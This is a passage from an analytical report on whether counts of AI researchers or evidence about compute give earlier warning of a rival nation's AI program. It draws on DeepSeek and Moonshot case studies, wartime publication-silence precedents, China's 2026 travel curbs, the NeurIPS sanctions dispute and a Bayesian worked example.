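where H is the number of human researchers, E is the compute available for running models, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. The second term depends on chips and on the models a program can use, not on its universities.

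Suppose one country has 1,000 top human researchers and enough compute to run 7,000 AI researchers, while another has 1,190 top human researchers and enough compute to run 1,000 AI researchers. The second country has 19 percent more human researchers, but its combined total is only 2,190, compared with 8,000 in the first. If its AI models also need twice as much compute for the same work, its total drops to 1,690. This example assumes that an AI can fully replace a human researcher, which is not yet true, so it shows the direction of the change but not its present size.

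Having a slightly older model could be expensive too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. It compared them with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research problems, with at least two experts per problem. The same coding agent wrote the code for every model, so only the models' judgment varied. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the best expert's score with 2.3 times less experimental compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt.

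The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead over experts may be small. But since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. At that rate, a laboratory whose models are six months behind gets a quarter as much from each experiment, and a sevenfold disadvantage in chips becomes a 28-fold one. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 14 months, the same lag would reduce what it gets from each experiment by only about a quarter. Jaffe and Sherburn found no such acceleration when they measured final scores instead of compute, so the faster rate may not last.

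Chinese developers can reduce this handicap by using American models, if they can get them. Epoch AI notes that American laboratories could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. It considers AI research labor an uncertain factor that could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

### What human talent can still indicate

People still matter when a program uses AI agents, because the program slows down at whatever step it cannot automate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that human labor could become the bottleneck if agents can help with only some parts of research. Compute for experiments could also become a bottleneck.

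People have their clearest advantage over AI models in choosing what research to work on. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which models read 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 77 percent expected for other human researchers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six models for research proposals based on the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what scientists published in 2026. The models were good at predicting broad directions but far worse at concrete approaches.

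Both tests reward agreement with other people, so a model with an unusual but excellent idea would score badly. If the tests are even roughly right, though, the most valuable researchers in 2027 will be the small group who choose the problems. Who directs a laboratory's research would then be a better sign of its strength than how many people it employs.

Counts of people are also more informative about some countries than others. In the example above, humans supply 54 percent of the research labor in the country with few chips but only 12.5 percent in the country with many. An American analyst can therefore still learn a good deal about China's program by counting its researchers, while a Chinese analyst doing the same for the United States would miss most of the research labor there.

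## Which evidence appears first

A sign of a rival's program has three dates: when the event happens, when outsiders could first learn of it, and when someone does. Huawei began clearing land for a data center at Horinger in October 2023, after an official ceremony, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Satellites could photograph the site within days. Epoch AI's report came out in November 2026, 37 months after the clearing began, when three buildings were already running.

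Lead time counts from the date evidence becomes public. Evidence about people can therefore describe an earlier event than other evidence does and still give a later warning, if nobody publishes it for a year.

### Two timelines

The first timeline follows one researcher. The times for study, hiring and a first paper are ordinary values assumed for the example. The delay for the dataset is the range across the three editions of the Global AI Talent Tracker.

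| Step | Usual duration | When outsiders can read it |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | 4 years | When a ministry or university announces the program |
| Doctorate | About 5 years | From the student's first papers |
| Hiring | Weeks to months | When the employer or the new employee makes it public, if either does |
| First paper | 6 to 12 months after hiring | The day it appears |
| Dataset | 6 to 15 months after the conference | The day it appears |

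Someone who entered university in 2015 and finished a doctorate in 2024 might submit their first company paper to NeurIPS in May 2025, present it in December and enter Carnegie's national count in September 2026. An outsider could have followed that person's career for years by then, but the count would first include them eleven years after they entered university. A company that hires people straight from their first degree shortens this sequence by five years.

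The second timeline follows one large model. The times for chips and construction come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and the training run is as long as those in the earlier examples.

| Step | Usual duration | When outsiders can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip order | About 6 months for tens of thousands of chips | In a supplier's quarterly accounts, as part of a total |
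| Permit | Varies by place | When a local government posts it, if it does |
| Construction | 1 to 2 years, or 2 to 3 for the largest sites | Within days of land clearing, in satellite images |
| Power-up | About 5 months after the roof is on | From cooling equipment and moving fans |
| Training run | About 3 months | Usually not at all |
| Release | Weeks to months after training | The same day |

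These steps overlap, because a company orders chips while its building goes up. An ordinary project takes roughly one and a half to two and a half years from land clearing to release, but individual sites vary much more. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for construction alone, and xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

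Compute gives earlier warning of larger projects. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. In the United States, the wait for a grid connection has also grown, from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* Small projects give almost no warning because developers can rent hundreds or even a few thousand chips within days. That is enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ operations, the same order of magnitude as DeepSeek's V3.

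### How late the author counts arrive

MacroPolo (2020) published the first edition of the tracker on 9 June 2020, six months after the conference it covered. MacroPolo calls the next edition a "2023 update", but Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest* (2024) announced it on 6 March 2024, 15 months after the December 2022 conference. The Carnegie Endowment published its edition on 23 September 2026, a little over nine months after the December 2025 conference. Authors submit their papers in May, so the research was at least 12, 21 and 16 months old when the three editions came out.

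When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the newest edition covered a conference held 25 months earlier and still put the United States well ahead of China as a workplace. China was probably drawing level at about that time, but no published count showed this until The Economist's in March 2026.

Most of the delay was avoidable. The Economist took only about three months after the conference. An intelligence agency with AI tools like Carnegie's could run the count before the conference opens, in the week when NeurIPS lists its accepted papers, though it would still be counting research finished months earlier.

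### Satellite images, permits and company filings

Low-resolution satellite images are the fastest of these sources. Epoch AI can get one roughly every three days, weather permitting, and it will show cleared land and new roofs. Epoch estimates a site's power by counting the fans on its cooling units, which requires high-resolution images that are available only sporadically. Epoch's timeline for Horinger has no observation between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, so a second building that started up in July could have run unnoticed for eight months.

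Even a sharp image doesn't show exactly when a building started operating. Epoch used blurred fans and cars parked outside to infer that one Horinger building was running. Without such clues, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

Permits provide earlier evidence because companies apply for them before they build. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that American data centers normally need air quality permits for their backup generators, and that the applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. But permitting practices vary by local government and even more by country, and some sites have no permit online. China publishes some notices. In September 2026, a local government announced that another Horinger building had passed its completion filing, and Epoch expects the building to start operating about three months later.

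A permit can also be misleading. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, so anyone who relied on the original plan would have expected the compute too soon.

Company filings appear regularly but lack detail. Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, and Epoch assumes that chips go into service about a quarter after their sale. But Nvidia's accounts don't list what each Chinese customer bought, and a private company like DeepSeek doesn't have to publish accounts.

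Evidence of smuggling appears last. In September 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of trade in 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The analysis came between nine months and almost three years after the shipments. This delay matters a great deal when assessing China, because Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the country's compute.

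Some readers get the evidence sooner than others. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a private model of data center activity based partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch's database is free but covers an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch often cannot determine who uses a data center because AI companies keep many of their rental agreements secret.

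### DeepSeek, sign by sign

DeepSeek is the best case for testing which signs came first, because its founder gave interviews and the company published its models. The table shows when each sign appeared relative to the release of R1 on 20 January 2025.

| Sign | Happened | Readable by outsiders | Months before R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's cluster of about 10,000 A100 chips | 2021 | 2022 at the latest | At least 24 |
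| Announcement of a new AI research body | 14 April 2023 | Same day | 21 |
| Hiring for large models | From late 2022 | 23 May 2023 | 20 |
| First models and papers | November 2023 to January 2024 | As they appeared | 15 to 12 |
| V2 model and paper | May 2024 | Same month | 8 |
| Preview of R1 | 20 November 2024 | Same day | 2 |
| V3 model | December 2024 | Same month | Less than 1 |

High-Flyer discussed its chips openly. Baptista reviewed the fund's websites and WeChat posts for Reuters and found descriptions of the larger cluster and of one with 1,100 A100s that started up in 2020. In 2022 the fund's researchers gave a talk at an Nvidia conference about using the larger cluster efficiently to train AI models. Satellite analysts would probably have missed that cluster, because ten thousand H100s draw about 13 megawatts, A100s draw less, and Epoch warns that its database leaves out many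 sites under 100 megawatts.

A careful analyst in 2022 could have calculated that the cluster's 10,000 A100s, running for 90 days at 35 percent utilization, would perform about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly twice Epoch's estimate for R1. But the obvious explanation for a hedge fund's chips was trading, and even a business partner who heard Liang Wenfeng talk about a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models dismissed the plan. "We didn't take him seriously," the partner recalled in an account first published by the Financial Times and repeated in Fortune (2025), because he thought only giants like ByteDance and Alibaba could do it.

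High-Flyer's announcement in April 2023 removed much of the doubt about the purpose of the chips. The fund said it would concentrate its resources on a new, independent body to explore "the essence of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work). *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks* (Xu, 2023) reported it in English three days later. Mistaken rumors had quickly spread in the Chinese market that the fund would use AI to trade stocks, and its managing director had to deny them.

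The hiring became public last, although it started before the announcement. In an interview in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), Liang said that recruitment began at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. The chips therefore came about a year before the new recruits, the reverse of the order assumed in the case for talent. But High-Flyer already employed AI researchers and lent some of them to DeepSeek.

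Liang said that people who had graduated within the past year or two held most of DeepSeek's core technical posts. An analyst who judged a team by its experience would have misread this as a sign that DeepSeek was less likely to succeed.

By the end of May 2023, anyone who read Chinese could have learned that DeepSeek had the chips, the money and the intention to build a general model. This was enough to put DeepSeek on a short watch list, but not to forecast that it would rival OpenAI. The most useful evidence was the company's own statement of its plans, which is neither talent data nor compute data.

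The first good evidence of the quality of DeepSeek's team came from its models and papers. In the month V2 was released, Clark (2024), an Anthropic co-founder, concluded in his newsletter, *Import AI 372*, that DeepSeek had a team that "deeply understands the infrastructure required to train ambitious models". He was also struck by its engineers' skill at writing low-level code for Nvidia's chips. He inferred the team's quality from the V2 paper, rather than using talent data to predict the model.

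Chinese competitors reacted even faster. Yu, who interviewed Liang again in July 2024, notes that Zhipu AI cut a price five days after V2's release, and that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. A cautious reader could have concluded that DeepSeek was now among the best developers of open models. The American frontier still looked distant, since Liang estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much computing power as the world leaders to get the same results.

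Readers who don't know Chinese had to wait at least four months to read that interview. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated it after DeepSeek previewed R1 in November, and by then called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". It also cited an analyst's guess that the company had access to more than 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, compared with the 10,000 A100s it acknowledged. The public evidence about DeepSeek's compute was three years old at that point and might have understated it by a factor of five, but anyone could test the company's latest model.

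The wider public noticed DeepSeek only after R1 was released. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek's Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025), published eight days after the release, describes days of growing talk at Davos and among engineers. Zegart and Johnston's study of who had built the models followed in April.

### How many others gave the same signs

DeepSeek's lead times mean little without a count of the companies that looked similar and failed. In July 2024, Yu counted seven Chinese startups building large models, including DeepSeek, and Liang expected two or three of the other six to survive.

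Those seven almost certainly included Moonshot and Zhipu AI. If so, at least three of the seven had come within months of the frontier by 2026. An analyst could have drawn up the list from company announcements alone, and warning about all seven would have been right in at least three cases, which is a good rate for intelligence work.

Other Chinese hedge funds would be a closer comparison. Caixin Global's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) reports that Ubiquant and Beijing Renaissance Era were also involved in large models, that many such funds were recruiting for AI, and that Ubiquant's researchers said they had reproduced R1. No model from either fund is among those now closest to the frontier. But the article dates from April 2025, after R1 had given every fund a reason to copy High-Flyer, so it does not show how often such hiring had failed to produce results before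 R1.

### Moonshot AI

Moonshot is a better case for following individuals. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, was in MacroPolo's sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors, but an analyst reading the tracker in June 2020 would have seen him only as part of a percentage. Even if the analyst had known his name, there would have been little reason to expect him to return to China, since few comparable researchers did.

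The useful sign came in 2023, when Yang founded Moonshot. Sheehan and Zhuang note that he had been lead author of widely cited papers written with some of the world's most influential AI researchers, a record anyone could have checked at the time. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Clark, in *Import AI 421*, called it "a great Chinese open weight model". An analyst who started watching Yang in 2023 would have had about two years' warning. The follow-up study that traced his career came out five months after the model.

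Moonshot's compute is harder to date. Moonshot raised more than a billion dollars, and by Epoch's figures a company with that much money can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. It could also have rented them, in which case a list of chip owners would not have included Moonshot.

### Possible false alarms

The United Arab Emirates recruited AI researchers early and openly. It founded a graduate university for AI in Abu Dhabi in 2019 and hired the university's president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon. In 2023 a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released the Falcon models, which for a time ranked among the best open ones. An analyst who predicted in 2020 that the country would build large language models would have been right, but the country has not so far developed a frontier program.

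This is only a possible false alarm. The country may yet catch up, and American restrictions on chip exports may have held it back more than any shortage of researchers. MacroPolo's tracker would not have helped in either case, because its sample for the Middle East was too small.

Compute data could mislead an analyst about the Emirates too. The huge data center campus that the American and Emirati governments announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025 is meant largely for American companies. Satellite images could therefore show frontier-scale computing in a country without its own frontier program.

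Singapore and South Korea are better documented. Between 2022 and 2025, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions, Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th, and South Korea's KAIST from 15th to third. Neither country has produced a frontier model. Warnings based on these jumps would so far have been wrong for both countries, although three years may be too short to judge.

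### Which warning comes first at each horizon

Talent data is one of the few indicators of a national AI program's strength five to ten years ahead. A first degree and a doctorate take about nine years, while a new chip factory, the slowest step in expanding compute, takes four to five. Talent figures can still mislead. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* described a MacroPolo analysis, published more than five years before R1, which found that the number of Chinese AI researchers had grown tenfold in a decade. The article treated this partly as a weakness, because most of them lived abroad. The case for using talent data this far ahead rests on China alone. The examples of the Emirates, Singapore and South Korea are reasons not to treat a growing talent pool as a forecast.

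The best evidence one to two years ahead depends on the size of the project. For a very large one, construction gives the earliest reliable warning. At Horinger, for example, a building was already going up in August 2026, and Epoch expects it to start running in February 2028. For smaller companies, the founding announcement may be the best sign. It came 21 months before R1 for DeepSeek and about two years before Kimi K2 for Moonshot. High-Flyer's chips were visible even earlier, but until it announced DeepSeek they looked like a trading system. This evidence comes from only two companies, both Chinese and both well known because they succeeded.

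In the final months before R1, the developer's own releases gave the clearest warning. V2 came out eight months before R1 and the preview two months before, and counts of authors and chips were less current and less specific. This judgment rests on one company that published nearly everything it built. If a laboratory kept its models private, analysts would have to rely on weaker signs, such as a burst of hiring or a new data center starting up, and neither would show how good the model was.

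## Which evidence is harder to hide, and how to combine the two

DeepSeek published freely, but a state that wanted to hide its AI program would keep its models private, stop its researchers from publishing and disguise its data centers. Some kinds of evidence would disappear sooner than others, and a sudden stop in publishing can itself be a sign of a hidden program.

### Two wartime precedents

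In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that recent foreign science journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, a result Western physicists would normally have discussed. He concluded that they were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

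Flyorov was right that the work existed and was secret, but he could not tell from the journals how large it was or how far it had got. Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on bomb research since the autumn of 1941, and the army recalled him from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

He was also a little lucky, because the silence began before the United States decided to build a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a group of physicists tried in the spring of 1939 to restrict knowledge of chain reactions. That attempt failed, but American journals began withholding such papers in 1940, about two years before the US Army took over the project. A reader in Moscow in early 1941 would have found much the same gap in the journals, although the United States then had only a modest research effort. The gap was good evidence that Western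 physicists thought a bomb possible, but weaker evidence that anyone was building one.

TIME reported that American scientific bodies had publicly announced "voluntary censorship" of publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little nonsecret research to print that it now appeared once a month instead of twice. A thin journal alone would have been poor evidence of a bomb, since many physicists had left for radar and other war work. Flyorov had better evidence because he knew which subject the missing papers were on and who should have been writing them.

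In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, calculated with Otto Frisch that a uranium bomb was feasible, and he wanted to know whether Germany was building one. By his own later account, he read German journals and the lists of physics lectures that one of them printed each term. Most physicists were at their usual universities, teaching their usual subjects. He concluded that Germany had not gathered them for a large project.

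Peierls was right too. The German uranium project employed only several dozen scientists, many of them part-time. British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), though by then Britain also had reports from agents and informants. The lecture lists could not have ruled out a small project. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German effort, kept his university chair while he worked on reactors.

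Peierls's kind of evidence is easier to interpret, because a name on a lecture list shows where someone is, while a missing paper has many possible causes. Today, course catalogs, thesis committees and conference committees can also show where someone is. For example, NeurIPS (2026) lists Yisen Wang of Peking University as an organizer of this year's tutorials.

A state that knows how Flyorov detected the US bomb project can avoid being exposed in the same way. Liu's *停更学术期刊,让美国原子弹计划露了馅* retells the story for readers of China's Global Times. The US Army fenced off remote sites and vetted everyone who worked there, but the project was exposed when papers stopped appearing in journals. The obvious precaution is to let researchers go on publishing minor or old results, and they may have many of these unpublished. The *Physical Review* received papers on the discovery of plutonium in 1941 and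 printed them in 1946. APS News (2024) quotes a letter in which the physicist Edward Condon agreed that further delay was useless, but still advised more checks because of "spy scare hysteria". The war had been over for months by then, so a gap in publication can also continue after the original reason for it has ended.

### How much silence is normal now

Flyorov could learn something from silence because physicists normally published, but the companies that build frontier models often withhold the details that matter. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of Stanford's latest AI Index, reports that developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without their training code and made only four fully open-source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts or training data sizes of their main models. The average score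 on an index of developers' openness rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Silence tells an analyst less when researchers are often silent anyway. The likelihood ratio of a sign is its probability if there is a secret program, divided by its probability if there isn't. The first probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the second. If 5 percent of senior academics in a field go quiet in an ordinary year, silence could have a ratio as high as 20. If 80 percent of a company's researchers publish nothing anyway, the ratio can't exceed 1.25. Silence is therefore most informative about academics and least informative about the staff of frontier companies, whom a secret program would most want.

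In national totals, ordinary turnover would hide researchers who stopped publishing because they had joined a secret program. If 30 percent of the roughly 10,500 NeurIPS 2025 authors who worked in China had no paper at the conference the following year, a secret program that had recruited 100 of them would account for only about 3 percent of those absences.

Commercial secrecy, an ordinary job change and a state program look alike from outside. A professor who joins either an unannounced startup or a closed military institute stops publishing, disappears from the university's website and may not update a public profile. When Mira Murati was recruiting 20 of OpenAI's employees, an outsider could have seen people leave before knowing where they were going.

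Even the disappearance of a whole group isn't conclusive, because one company can hire ten senior authors in a month. Their silences therefore can't be treated as independent events. If each author had an independent 10 percent chance of going quiet in a given year, all ten would do so in the same year only once in ten billion years.

Conference rules can also make researchers seem less productive than they are. In 2026 the AI conference IJCAI began charging $100 for each extra paper when an author's name appeared on more than one submission. According to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, leading researchers commonly had eight or more papers accepted in earlier years, but in 2026 no corresponding author had more than four. An analyst who saw only the author lists might think that the field's most productive researchers had halved their output, when they may simply have submitted more selectively.

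### Limits on travel

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026), which relies on anonymous sources, reported that Chinese agencies had begun restricting foreign travel by AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. People doing advanced work that the government considers strategically important now need official approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies are asking top researchers to hand over their passports, and that the controls began at DeepSeek earlier in the year.

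China has long held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies (Fortune, 2026), but controls on private AI companies are new. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* interprets the new controls as a sign that Beijing increasingly treats technical talent as a strategic asset. Further rules, on sending technical staff abroad, took effect in July.

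The institute's reading is reasonable, but the limits are weak evidence of a secret program. A government that only wanted to protect its companies' trade secrets, or to stop foreign rivals from hiring their staff, would impose the same limits. They also cover founders and executives, who would be unlikely recruits for a secret program.

China's travel restrictions will make talent data harder to use. A researcher who stays in China because an employer holds their passport counts toward the retention rate the same as one who stays for a better job. If retention rises after 2026, analysts will not be able to credit the whole rise to the strength of Chinese industry. Foreign researchers will also have fewer chances to hear from Chinese colleagues about their work.

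However, to restrict travel, the Chinese government has had to decide which people matter most to AI. A list of the employees who need approval to travel would therefore be far more useful to an analyst than a list of conference authors.

### The dispute over NeurIPS

KrASIA reported that Chinese researchers and companies were "front and center" at NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025, where ByteDance was a top-tier sponsor with a recruiting booth. Three months later, a mistake in the rules for the next conference led to calls in China for a boycott.

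On 23 March 2026, the NeurIPS organizers published a handbook that linked to the US Treasury's sanctions search tool, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The tool covers more sanctions lists than NeurIPS has to follow. Taken literally, the handbook's rule barred submissions from companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The Wire China (2026) also names the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

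The China Association for Science and Technology responded on 26 March. It accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (quoted in Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). It stopped paying for scientists to attend and said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers in its funding programs. Some researchers elsewhere joined the protest, including Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who refused to review papers.

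NeurIPS apologized on 27 March, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers. It replaced the link and said that, as in earlier years, it welcomed submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals". The Wire China reports that the fallout continued, with some Chinese scientists turning down invitations to help oversee the reviews.

Authors submit their papers in May, so the timing of the dispute makes it harder to compare the 2026 conference with earlier ones. If one in five authors working in China stayed away and nothing else changed, China's share of authors would fall from 41 to 36 percent and America's would rise from 34 to 37 percent, which would put the United States back in first place even though it had gained no researchers.

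The effect may prove smaller than that. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that Tie-Yan Liu, founding president of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, is one of 13 invited speakers at NeurIPS 2026. He is the first to give an invited talk in the main hall while holding a post at a mainland Chinese university or institute.

Submissions to IJCAI are another reason to doubt that official disapproval keeps many Chinese authors away. The China Computer Federation moved the conference from its A list to its B list, and these rankings matter for promotion at Chinese universities. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 percent of the total. A downgrade is milder than a boycott, so the comparison is only suggestive.

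Attendance is a worse guide than authorship. China had the most registrants of any country at IJCAI in Bremen, with 669, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese researchers there. Bo An, a vice-chair of the program committee, attributed much of the gap to visa refusals at the German consulate in Guangzhou. An analyst who saw only the low turnout might have blamed Beijing's travel limits instead.

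### What North Korean papers reveal

North Korean researchers publish so little that an analyst can learn more from the papers they do publish than from the gaps between them. Hyuk Kim, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, surveyed the country's AI research for the website 38 North in January 2024. He found work on checking whether people wore face masks correctly, on nuclear reactor safety and on war-game simulations that used reinforcement learning. Some of the researchers had worked with foreign scholars, including Chinese ones.

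An earlier study from the same center, published by Joshua Pollack and Scott LaFoy in 2018, covered all of science. They collected about 1,300 papers that North Koreans had written with foreign coauthors and judged that roughly 100 had some significance for weapons or for technology with military uses.

Each such paper gives an outsider the name of an institute, a research subject and a set of colleagues, which is a lot to know about a closed state. The war-game research is fair evidence of military interest in AI but poor evidence of program strength, because a small simulation needs few chips and the authorities decide what may appear abroad. Kim also pointed to cloud computing as a possible way around sanctions on hardware. A cloud provider's customer records might reveal this, though author lists would not.

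### Hiding chips and hiding people

The three things a secret program needs most are easy to hide in different respects.

| | Easier to hide | Harder to hide |
|---|---|---|
| A large data center | Who uses it, and for what | Construction, power supply and cooling |
| Rented compute | The real customer, and what the chips are running | Payments, and the owner's records |
| Staff | Where they work now, and on what | Their earlier papers, degrees and colleagues |

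Large data centers are the hardest of the three to conceal, because satellites can photograph them during construction. Rented compute is much easier to hide. The building may be well known and full of ordinary customers, so only someone with access to the contracts would notice an unusual customer.

Staff are somewhere in between, depending largely on how many there are. A state can hide where a researcher works, but it can't recall papers the researcher has already published. Researchers, their families and their former colleagues can also talk. A team of 30 who already work in one laboratory might attract no attention for years. A program that had to recruit 500 people from dozens of universities would leave many employers, students and coauthors wondering where they had gone.

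The size of the project therefore matters more than the choice between people and chips. AI Futures Project estimated that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without being clearly caught. According to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index, the world had the equivalent of about 17.1 million H100 chips by 2025. Applying the estimate to that stock gives a rough idea of what such a program could do:

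1. The hidden share would be between 17,000 and 240,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Running for 90 days at 35 percent utilization, they would perform between 4.6 × 10²⁵ and 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations.
3. The earlier estimate for GPT-4 was 2.2 × 10²⁵, so even the smallest hidden program could train a model of that size twice over.
4. After three years of fivefold annual growth since GPT-4, a frontier run would need about 2.8 × 10²⁷ operations, which is 4 to 60 times what the hidden chips could do in 90 days.

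At the top of the range, a state could nearly make up the difference by running the chips for a year instead of three months. At the bottom, it could do so only if its researchers found much more efficient methods. Staff skill, which a chip count would not reveal, matters most in this case, where the compute is small enough to hide.

### The case for combining the two

People who design verification for AI agreements assume that a determined state can defeat any single method, so they want several that fail for different reasons. A cheating state would then have to defeat them all. In 2025, Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on hardware, such as security features built into AI chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on personnel, for example through whistleblower programs.

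Suppose each of six methods has a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret program. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent (1 − 0.7⁶) if the methods are independent, but only 30 percent if they all fail in the same circumstances. Adding a seventh method therefore helps only if it can succeed when the other six fail.

Evidence about hardware and personnel works well together because hiding a data center does not stop its engineers from talking. Chips also indicate what a program could attempt but, as with High-Flyer's cluster, not its purpose, for which personnel are better evidence.

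Nuclear inspectors already work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares a state's declarations about its nuclear material with satellite images and with scientific papers by the state's researchers. A paper on a process that the state says it doesn't use gives inspectors a reason to ask questions.

Personnel evidence depends on people being free to speak, which is its main weakness. An engineer in a police state risks far more by reporting a violation than one in California does. If nobody comes forward, that is only weak evidence that there is nothing to report. Interviews can be scripted, and the travel limits of 2026 make it harder for Chinese researchers to talk to anyone outside the country. An agreement that relies on personnel for verification would probably need to protect them, for example by giving them the right to be interviewed abroad with their families.

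### A worked example

An analyst can combine signs using Bayes' rule, which also shows how adding them up can lead to mistakes. The analyst starts with the odds that something is true (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it isn't) and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new sign.

1. An analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret frontier program. The odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11.
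2. A group of senior authors goes silent. The analyst judges this three times as likely if there is a program, so the odds rise to 0.33 and the probability to 25 percent.
3. A large, unexplained cluster of chips then appears, with a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds rise to 1.67 and the probability to about 63 percent.

The last step assumes that the two signs are independent, apart from any program that causes both. A commercial boom could violate that assumption, because it leads companies to hire professors away from universities and to build data centers quickly.

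Suppose that, without a program, the chance of a boom is one in eight. Such a group goes silent 70 percent of the time in a boom and 10 percent of the time otherwise. An unexplained cluster appears 45 percent of the time in a boom and 5 percent of the time otherwise. A secret program would produce such a cluster half the time, with or without a boom.

Before anyone goes silent, the chance of seeing the cluster is 50 percent with a program and 10 percent without one, so the likelihood ratio is 5. If there is no program, the silence raises the probability of a boom from one in eight to one in two, and the chance of seeing the cluster from 10 to 25 percent. The likelihood ratio of the cluster then falls to 2, the final odds to 0.67 and the probability of a program to 40 percent.

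The analyst can check for a boom directly. If professors in other fields of AI are also leaving for companies, or if the cluster has a paying tenant, the boom is the better explanation. If neither is true, the ratio moves back toward 5.

The starting estimate deserves as much scrutiny as the signs. An analyst who started at 1 percent instead of 10 would end at 13 percent if they treated the signs as independent, and at 6 percent if they allowed for a possible boom. Two analysts who agreed about every piece of evidence could still report 6 and 40 percent because they started from different estimates.

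Peierls's method can also bring the estimate back down. Suppose the analyst who had reached 40 percent finds most of the silent authors on their universities' current course lists, and judges this four times as likely if there is no program as if there is one. The probability of a program would fall to about 14 percent.
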